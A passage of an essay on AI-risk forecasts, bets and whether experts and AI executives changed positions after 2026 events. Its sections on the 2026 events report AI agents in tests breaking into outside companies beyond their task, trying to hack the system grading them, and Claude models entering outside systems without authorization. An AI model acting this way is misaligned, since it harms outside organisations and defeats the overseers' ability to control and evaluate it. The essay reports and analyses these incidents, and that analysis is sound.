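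Someone who expects the danger to come after 2100 can reasonably think a treaty is premature but may be needed later. They should become more interested in a treaty if AI advances much faster than expected. Yet the median skeptic said that an AI able to write long programs without bugs would not affect their estimate. The skeptics wanted to see progress in lethal technology, or AI seeking power in the real world.

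Economic growth is an even less reliable sign. Of the 22 participants, ten would become more worried about catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that AI was dangerously powerful, and others that people had learned to control it. So the reader of *AI 2040* who promised to support an agreement if growth passed 10% chose a condition that can be measured, but people disagree about what it would mean.

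### What has been settled since

At least one of the questions has almost certainly been answered. It was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved ones on David Hilbert's 1900 list and the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with the company's AI, Claude. The concerned group had put the chance of such a solution at 10% and the skeptics at 20%, but both groups had also said that it would barely change their estimates of the risk.

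Another question was whether a developer would try to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July 2026. The answer depends on whether stopping and restarting those agents counts as disabling the system, which is unclear from the wording. The answer to the best shared crux is even less clear. The agents gained resources outside their test environment, but the question requires an evaluator to find all three abilities, and people were able to shut these agents down.

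No international body yet meets the study's description. China's World AI Cooperation Organization, for example, does not include the United States. Another question, whether AI would predict events better than a team of ten superforecasters, depends on a contest in 2030. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still outperformed individual AI systems on one leading comparison.

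### Whether people would move as they said

The study gives reasons to doubt people's forecasts of how they would change their minds. In one question, two AI disasters occur within three years, the second much larger than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37%, up from 25% at the start. When they spent about an hour on a nearly identical question, it was 17%. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. These participants disagreed on whether a warning shot should make them more or less worried about extinction, though many advocates expect one to change people's minds. One possible reason for the disagreement is that a disaster people survive might push governments to act, which would lower the risk.

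Concerned participants also tended to say new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but within weeks three had lowered theirs because policymakers were paying attention. The published study includes no follow-up round, and the researchers expected to learn most in 2030, when nearly all the questions reach their deadlines. Someone will have to ask the same 22 people again to test the conditions they stated.

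The institute has since started a study that repeats its questions, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science, including how likely it was to help solve a Millennium Prize problem. The fourth wave, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered the possibility that AI would speed up its own development.

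In June 2026, the panel survey repeated a question from its first wave for the first time, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question, which participants had first answered a year earlier, was how AI would affect human society by 2040. Such a survey can record whether people's forecasts changed after the events of 2026. To tell whether they changed for the reasons people had predicted, researchers would need to ask participants beforehand what would change their minds.

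### A joint statement by opponents

Two groups of writers have tried to find common ground without a mediator. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. The same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the world gradually, as earlier inventions had. That November, members of both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

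According to a summary, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that both sides agreed alignment remains unsolved, so training alone cannot make AI safe. They also thought AI would be about as important to the economy as the internet, even if it kept failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. They wanted developers to be open about their work and accept independent audits, and governments to get better at tracking AI. They also wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own and to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

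None of these measures is a treaty, but a treaty would be easier to verify if governments could track AI development. The statement mainly shows that people can agree on policy without first agreeing on the forecast. After eight weeks, the institute's participants had barely changed their views on the risk of catastrophe, but nobody had asked them to draft a list of measures they could all support.

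The two groups' forecasts differ most clearly about what happens once AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate rapidly at that point, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expect economic growth to remain gradual. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict "speed limits" on its progress. Outsiders could check these claims by measuring how long new abilities take to reach ordinary workplaces, and whether AI improves faster after it takes over most of the research. For the test to be fair, the two groups would need to agree in advance on the measures and on how large a change would count as evidence.

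*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from Kapoor and Narayanan's side, argues that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views, and hard to understand one while committed to the other. The institute's participants could summarize their opponents' arguments accurately, but that may require less understanding than seeing why anyone finds those arguments convincing.

### From risk to treaties

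Only two of the 37 questions in *Roots of Disagreement* concerned international regimes, and both asked how a regime would affect the risk, not what would make participants support it. The concerned group's estimate of the risk fell to 9% when they assumed that governments enforced a six-month pause. Participants may have expected the pause itself to make AI safer, or they may have thought that governments able to agree on a pause would probably handle other dangers well too. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants reasoned in the second way, so the answers are weak evidence of how much good a treaty would do.

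We can't infer which policy someone supports from their estimate of the risk either. One skeptic in the study thought a 1% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". This person may already support strong rules, and a study that recorded only the estimate would miss it. In the earlier worked example, a treaty was worth supporting above a 16% risk, and none of the events in the study would bring the median skeptic even to 2%. From those numbers alone, a reader might conclude that these skeptics would never support such a treaty.

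Polls often ask people which policies they support without asking what would change their minds. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, for example, asked Americans about waiting to develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable. The pollsters chose that condition, so the result does not show which conditions respondents would have named themselves. It also does not show what would change the minds of the few who supported unregulated development.

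In a better survey, researchers would describe a specific treaty and a specific event, such as a trial in which inspectors find eight of ten hidden training runs. They would ask respondents whether they support the treaty now, how likely they think the event is, and whether they would support the treaty if the event happened and if it did not. They could then count how many people would change their position after each result. They could also identify opponents who say they would support the treaty whatever the result. Those people either have a reason to wait for the trial or have not noticed that they should support the treaty already.

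## Past predictions and accusations of moved goalposts

Surveys record how people expect to react to future evidence, while the history of their predictions shows how they reacted when events went against them. Critics accuse AI skeptics of redefining intelligence whenever a machine passes a test, and accuse people who warn about AI of replacing each failed warning with a later one. If either accusation is right, that side's statements about what would change their minds are worth little, because they would find a new reason to keep their position.

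Some people have dropped a test of machine intelligence and admitted they were wrong about it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. After Deep Blue won a game against the world champion in 1996, he said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." In 2023 he said that language models were making some of his core beliefs collapse.

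### What skeptics said language models could not do

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that everyone knows an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, but no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun doesn't appear to have called the example a mistake. He has since talked more about physical skills, such as a teenager learning to drive in about 20 hours, but he was already using the driving example in 2022, so he did not invent it to replace the table example.

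LeCun also had a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of sending the answer off course, and the model can never recover, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 0.1% chance of making an answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none. LeCun concluded from this reasoning in 2023 that language models that write one token at a time were doomed. The arithmetic is right, but models can now check their work, go back to revise it, and use other programs to find mistakes. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of code. If each line had carried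 even a one-in-a-million chance of an error that nobody could fix, the proof would have had about one chance in 24 million of being correct.

Some of LeCun's other claims are harder to check. In May 2024 he told the Financial Times that language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", which lets him reject any definition he considers unreasonable. In January 2025 he made a better prediction, because it had a date. He said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central part of an AI system. He has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop an alternative, which is good evidence that he believes this.

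LeCun has "zero concerns" about the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed test environments. Poor test design may explain why the agents got out, but not how systems that supposedly cannot plan hacked other companies.

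Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, has been more willing to name tests. In May 2022, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- Follow a movie and explain its characters' motives
- Answer questions reliably about a novel
- Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from plain instructions
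- Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Marcus offered Musk $100,000 if AI managed at least three of the five tasks. Musk did not reply. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three. The change makes the bet easier for him to win, but he labeled it as a change and dated it, and he had said from the start that the bet was about *general* intelligence.

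In December 2024, Marcus made a new bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* keeps four of the five earlier tasks and drops the kitchen task so that the result does not depend on robots. The six new tasks include writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. AI can fail only two tasks, so it has to do at least one of these three for Brundage to win.

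The new standard is therefore much stricter. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. But on a related question, they gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030. The later deadline explains part of the difference. But Brundage agreed to the harder list, and the two men made the mathematical task easier after an expert raised concerns. The 2022 offer also still stands on its original terms. Marcus would be moving the goalposts only if he lost by the old standard and cited the new one.

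In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. That is his own count, and a panel of judges will decide the bet. Some of his other predictions for 2029 are much vaguer. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists his predictions that human experts will still far outclass AI in "plenty of jobs" and that "pure LLMs" will still make errors. He could say that almost any system that uses other software is not a pure LLM.

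### Mathematical research as a test

Mathematics is a useful test because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck as saying that a year earlier, people thought language models might never "go beyond their training data". That May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry (Fortune, 2026).

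In August, a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. At least 41.6% of these points were already known to obey the hypothesis, and Anthropic reported that Claude had raised that minimum to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Also in August, Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

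Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis three months later. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Williams. These were bad misses, but none of these people had promised to change their view of AI if they were wrong.

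Two days after the announcement, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). But he argued that it had required extensive human guidance and a huge library of computer-checked mathematics, which fields like medicine lack. He compared it to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which was impressive but had not generalized to much else. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had made the same comparison in September about an AI solution to another Millennium problem, but he meant that mathematicians needed to rethink where their field was going.

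Marcus's objection about human help predates the proof. His 2024 list already required scientific discoveries "with little or no human involvement". He also says he predicted that year that AI would advance faster where computers can check the answers. He was less careful when he complained about the proof's length, which he gave as 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge later called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. The objection that nobody can understand such a proof is also old. Mathematicians said much the same about the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem in 1976.

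Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion. Williams quotes him calling the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". People had indeed linked the hypothesis to advanced AI. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes a hypothetical puzzle that only "a truly formidable superintelligence" could resolve. In a 2014 book, Nick Bostrom described an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis.

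But Bostrom's example is about an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal too far. He did not offer a proof as a sign that AI had become dangerous. Even the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study had not treated such a proof as a warning, so the people watching for danger had not agreed that it would be one.

### Warnings that now look early

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. Many people remember this as a claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Companies have since given away far more capable models.

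OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared misuse, not extinction, so the case is a poor example of a failed prediction of doom. Critics can fairly say that the caution was unnecessary for that model, but OpenAI said at the time that it was unsure about the decision, called it an experiment, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

Some early proposals for regulation now look much too strict. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict safety rules for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations. GPT-3, then three years old, had used about 3 × 10^23. PauseAI's proposed limit, set at the level of GPT-4, is also out of date. But people can propose a limit without predicting that the next model above it will cause a catastrophe. If each new generation of models had a 1% chance of causing one, there would be about a 90% chance of getting through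 ten generations safely, and most precautions would look foolish afterward.

A long run of safe models should still lower the confidence of anyone who thought each one was very dangerous. Someone who gave each generation a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe should have expected only an 11% chance of getting through ten without one. Few advocates published such odds, so outsiders can't tell how much confidence they should have lost. MIRI's 2025 proposed limit is lower than PauseAI's from 2024, so the limits have not simply risen as models improved, as the accusation of moved goalposts would suggest.

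Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 pause letter, is a better example of someone replacing one predicted date with another. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. In August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus accuses him of quietly moving the date. The second prediction differs slightly because it leaves out physical work and covers every digital task, but Musk did not explain what had gone wrong with the first. Both are forecasts of ability, so they are weak evidence of whether his warnings of danger are right.

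### Whether understanding human values was the hard part

A more important dispute is whether language models have already disproved an old argument for expecting disaster. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined someone asking a machine to get their mother out of a burning building. The machine blows up the building, which throws her out. He concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

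In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had made part of this problem much easier. It could judge outcomes about as well as most people, so it would know that the explosion was not what the person wanted. Developers might be able to train other systems to match such judgments. Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he did not claim that alignment was solved. But he thought MIRI's researchers should have become somewhat more optimistic.

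Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that the main difficulty had always been making an AI care about human values. A model can predict what people would approve of without having that as its goal. Bensinger drew this distinction in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, so MIRI did not invent it in response to GPT-4.

That answers the charge of moving the goalposts better than it answers Barnett's narrower point. Suppose a safe AI requires developers both to specify human values and to make the AI care about them. Someone who gave each step an independent 30% chance of success would put the overall chance at 9%. If GPT-4 showed that the first step was solved, the overall chance would rise to 30%. But someone who had always given the first step a 95% chance would go only from 28.5% to 30%. The two sides mainly disagree about how hard MIRI used to think the first step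 was, and MIRI had not published a number.

### The Olympiad bet

In 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, by 2025. Both recorded their odds, with Christiano at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) also wrote that if it happened, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%.

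These conditions are close to a model for others. Christiano did not say how far his estimates would fall if no AI won gold, but under the averaging rule from earlier, an 8% chance of gold means they should have fallen to about 23.7% and 28.3%.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced models that had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said its model had followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalls that he had once thought gold in 2025 was "really unlikely".

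Even this carefully worded bet was ambiguous. In a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said people were confused about whether the AI had to exist before the Olympiad or only by the end of 2025. He preferred the stricter reading. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favor, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano had agreed to give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if Yudkowsky won, because Yudkowsky had thought a gold medal twice as likely as Christiano had. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would then give Yudkowsky two-thirds of that trust. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit. A commenter thought even one bit was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that a much smaller update would be reasonable. Both men had thought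 gold unlikely. Early bettors on Manifold did better because they thought it more likely, and one reported pushing the market's estimate down from 58% to 40%.

The result may also have shown less about AI than the headlines suggested. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* explained which results would show something new and which would only generate hype. Afterward, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. This conclusion is easier to trust because the author had explained beforehand what different results would show.

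The bet did little to settle Christiano and Yudkowsky's wider disagreement about whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. Christiano had warned that they would not learn much from a gold medal about the nature of intelligence or whether progress is smooth in fields that attract a lot of investment. They had looked for better questions. Yudkowsky thought that the economy doubling within four years before the world ends was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano offered 25% odds on a similar period of fast growth before 2045, but Yudkowsky probably could not have collected his winnings before the catastrophe he expected. Neither man's odds on the Olympiad implied anything about whether inspectors could enforce a treaty.

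It is also hard to tell whether Christiano reacted as he had planned. In an October 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 40% chance that by 2040 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy. If his estimate was already that high before the gold medals, they may have changed it less than he expected.

### Telling revision from evasion

People should change a test when they learn it was bad. Four questions help to distinguish this from moving the goalposts. Did the person write down the test before the result was known? Did they admit that their prediction was wrong? Did their confidence change? If their new test is stricter, did they explain why?

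| Case | Written down first | Miss admitted | Confidence changed | Stricter criterion with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's pushed table | Yes | Apparently not | No sign of it | No, he relied on other examples he already had |
| Marcus's lists of tasks | Yes, with dates and stakes | Too early, since both deadlines are ahead | No sign of it | Yes, though he explained dropping the kitchen better than adding the hardest tasks |
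| OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 | The worry, but no threshold | In part, by reporting little misuse | Yes, it released the full model | No new criterion |
| MIRI on human values | The distinction, but no odds | MIRI denies a miss | No sign of it | No, the criterion dates from at least 2013 |

LeCun has the worst record of these cases, because he said "never" about something that soon happened and seems to have carried on as before. The GPT-2 case is closer to honest revision than to raising a false alarm. Marcus has not yet moved the goalposts, but he will be tested if AI does three of his 2022 tasks and he has to decide whether to concede. MIRI can show that its argument is old, but not how much evidence would weaken it.

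These questions can be unfair to people who make clear predictions. LeCun's table example could be proved wrong because it was specific. A skeptic who says only that AI lacks "true understanding" can't be proved wrong, and neither can an advocate who says only that disaster will come eventually. Someone who named a criterion, turned out to be wrong and said so, as Christiano did, should therefore get more credit than someone who never named one.

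## Who changed position after the events of 2026

In 2026, AI noticeably sped up AI research, and AI agents attacked outside computers during tests. People had warned about both for years, so their reactions help show whether they responded as their earlier statements suggested. Several heads of AI companies began asking for slower development. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown but agreed to limited cooperation with China. Almost nobody had said in advance that these events would change their position.

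### The events

It is hard for outsiders to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, describes how the company is handing a growing share of this work to AI systems, though they cannot yet design their successors without people. Anthropic's typical engineer was producing eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, according to Goldstein, but more code does not mean proportionally faster progress. In November, METR used the company's internal data to make a better estimate. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the faster improvement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't fully check the estimate.

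The attacks are easier to confirm because they had victims. Amodei notes that in the July break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has also reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorization, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident.

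Neither development clearly met a condition that anyone outside Anthropic had written down. For example, Altman's condition about AI that escapes and improves itself was only partly met.

### How Amodei's position changed

Dario Amodei is the best-documented case because he published his views repeatedly during the year. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that he expected both the United States and China to keep going unless there was very strong evidence of danger. That condition was vague, since people can disagree about how strong the evidence is.

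On 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He thought the method for building powerful AI was too simple to suppress. If companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. But he thought democracies could gain some time by restricting chip exports, and use it to build AI more carefully.

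Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* found Amodei's essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. A commenter on a repost of Mowshowitz's piece asked how Amodei could ever find evidence that would make China stop. If the most convincing evidence can come only from a more dangerous model, someone has to build that model first.

In February, months before the break-ins, Amodei was already thinking about a verified slowdown with China. He told the columnist Ross Douthat, in The New York Times' *Anthropic's Chief on A.I*, that he favored trying to negotiate restraints but doubted that countries would give up a technology that offered so much power.

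Anthropic went a little further in June. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the company as saying it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's support for a pause depended on laboratories in several countries stopping together. According to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, the company said a pause would also need rules for when it starts and ends, and someone to oversee compliance. Its condition for supporting a pause was therefore still incomplete.

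By 12 September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents could do. Faster progress gives researchers less time to fix serious problems, and the incident was evidence that such problems exist. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

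He gave more detail in a CBS interview the next day. According to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, he called the situation a warning sign but not a reason to panic, and admitted that he had not fully appreciated how such fast progress would feel. He rejected the superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar because it would permanently give up AI's medical benefits. He also suggested that a speed limit could be based partly on how fast outside evaluators said they could keep up. This would tie the limit to something observable, though a company could then speed up by hiring more evaluators or choosing less careful ones.

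Amodei's two reasons do not answer the objection he made in January. The break-ins happened at American companies and gave no evidence of whether Beijing would honor an agreement. He avoided the objection by proposing a more limited slowdown. Democratic countries would slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, and chip controls, which he had already recommended in January, would protect that lead. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He did change his position, but by less than the shift from "untenable" to "we must slow" suggests.

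In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei still rejected a pause, but he added a condition that he had not stated so plainly before. One of his reasons for continuing is that he believes people can build AI safely, and he wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This policy does not depend on China. But he did not say what evidence would change his belief, so outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to stopping.

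On 6 December, Amodei said he would support a global freeze if it was verifiable and included China. Betz reported that Amodei also warned against the United States delaying alone. He thought it very unlikely that Beijing would comply, according to 三立新聞網's *美中AI競賽白熱化！Anthropic執行長喊話全球暫停開發 唯開出1前提* (2026). His promise therefore commits him to little unless China offers to admit inspectors, in which case he would have to support a freeze or explain what was still missing. The statement also closely resembles what his company had written in June, before the break-ins, so the break-ins can't have produced the condition.

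Only one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down had a trigger written in advance. Anthropic's safety policy already included a threshold for AI-accelerated research, but nobody at the company seems to have said that an incident like the one at Hugging Face would make it ask for a slowdown. Amodei had written in a June essay that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind the biological ones. He deserves some credit for that forecast, but it didn't commit him to a particular response.

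His warning about the internet gave a range of six to twelve months from September 2026, so it can be tested between March and September 2027. Evaluators could check in a sealed environment whether any system had the necessary abilities by then. If none did, he should conclude that AI was advancing more slowly than he had feared. But he could credit the slowdown instead, unless he says beforehand how many months he expects it to add to that timeline.

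### Whether commercial interest explains the change

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, said Amodei's call for a slowdown smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from new rivals. Anthropic does stand to gain from some of what Amodei wants, because chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors and a freeze would preserve its lead over most other developers. Stan reported that the September essay also asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China.

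Amodei's support for a speed limit on automated AI research is harder to explain as self-interest. The limit would most constrain the companies that automate the most research, including Anthropic. Embedded evaluators would also see things that Anthropic would probably prefer to keep private. His support for these two proposals is therefore better evidence of sincerity than his support for chip controls.

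Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public is weak evidence either way. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Some critics think such warnings make the product sound powerful. Companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic's lawyers might have wanted the warning whether or not its executives were frightened.

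Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. Amodei argues that Anthropic starts a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which leads others to race too, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz adds that the company sometimes, but not always, accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing.

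The measures Anthropic has taken on its own are modest. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. If a new model arrives every four months, the wait covers about 12% of the time between models. During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model, so the company loses only the new model's improvement over it.

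Amodei has also had little success persuading others. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his latest proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

### The commitment that Anthropic withdrew

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause if a model's dangerous abilities exceeded the company's safeguards. In 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well" so far, according to a transcript by The Singju Post. In February 2026 the company removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

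Anthropic gave competition as the main reason for its new policy. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

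Critics reply that a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business. In November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organizers cited the February decision. The competition was also foreseeable in 2023, and earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a less careful rival was about to reach the same level of capability. Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception if that happened.

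Anthropic's reasoning also fits poorly with the "race to the top", the theory that companies imitate one another's safety practices. If other developers copy Anthropic's good practices, some may also copy its retreat from a commitment. Anthropic could answer that no rival had copied its promise to pause in a form that would have made a joint halt likely. That would be a good reason to think the promise had failed, but it would also be evidence against the theory.

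On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold covers both observed and expected speed-ups, and the company said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR had published its estimate of a twofold speed-up five days earlier, and it also said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. The company and its evaluator agreed that the acceleration was important but described the evidence for it differently.

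No public evidence shows that Anthropic dropped its promise in February because it expected to reach this threshold, though there is some reason to suspect it. That same month, Amodei said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was only a few years away. But Anthropic also faced competitive pressure, which would have been a reason to drop the promise even if the threshold had been far off. The company's internal forecasts from early 2026 could help settle the question, and embedded evaluators could ask to see them.

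Before the withdrawal, Anthropic's policy required it to pause at the threshold if its safeguards were not ready. The new policy lets Anthropic decide whether to pause. Twenty days after the filing, it announced the delay to its next model, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The old policy might have required a similar delay, but Anthropic chose when to begin this one and can choose when to end it.

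A notice period would make such promises more reliable. If Anthropic had been required to announce the change a year in advance, the old commitment would still have applied in November.

### Altman and Musk

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call in September, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. By then, the Institute for Progress had counted over 1,300 employees of AI companies who had signed the July statement on pacing, which means that many of the executives took this position after members of their own staff had.

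Altman's support was largely consistent with his 2023 proposal, which suggested that leading developers limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Since then, his own company had become the main example of the danger. He also said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

OpenAI's other conduct that week makes this less impressive. Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the postponement did not mean going without new money. On 29 September it introduced products that make AI more persistent and independent. During Altman's speech at the launch, the New York Times reported that people inside the company had raised safety concerns months before the break-ins and executives had dismissed those concerns. If the report is right, executives already had evidence, and it did not change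 what they did. The public break-ins may have mattered because they embarrassed the company as well as informing it.

Musk's agreement is even weaker evidence of a change of mind. In 2023 he signed the pause letter and also founded the AI company xAI to build the kind of systems covered by the proposed pause. He might sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. He could show that his position affects his conduct by naming the conditions under which xAI would delay a model.

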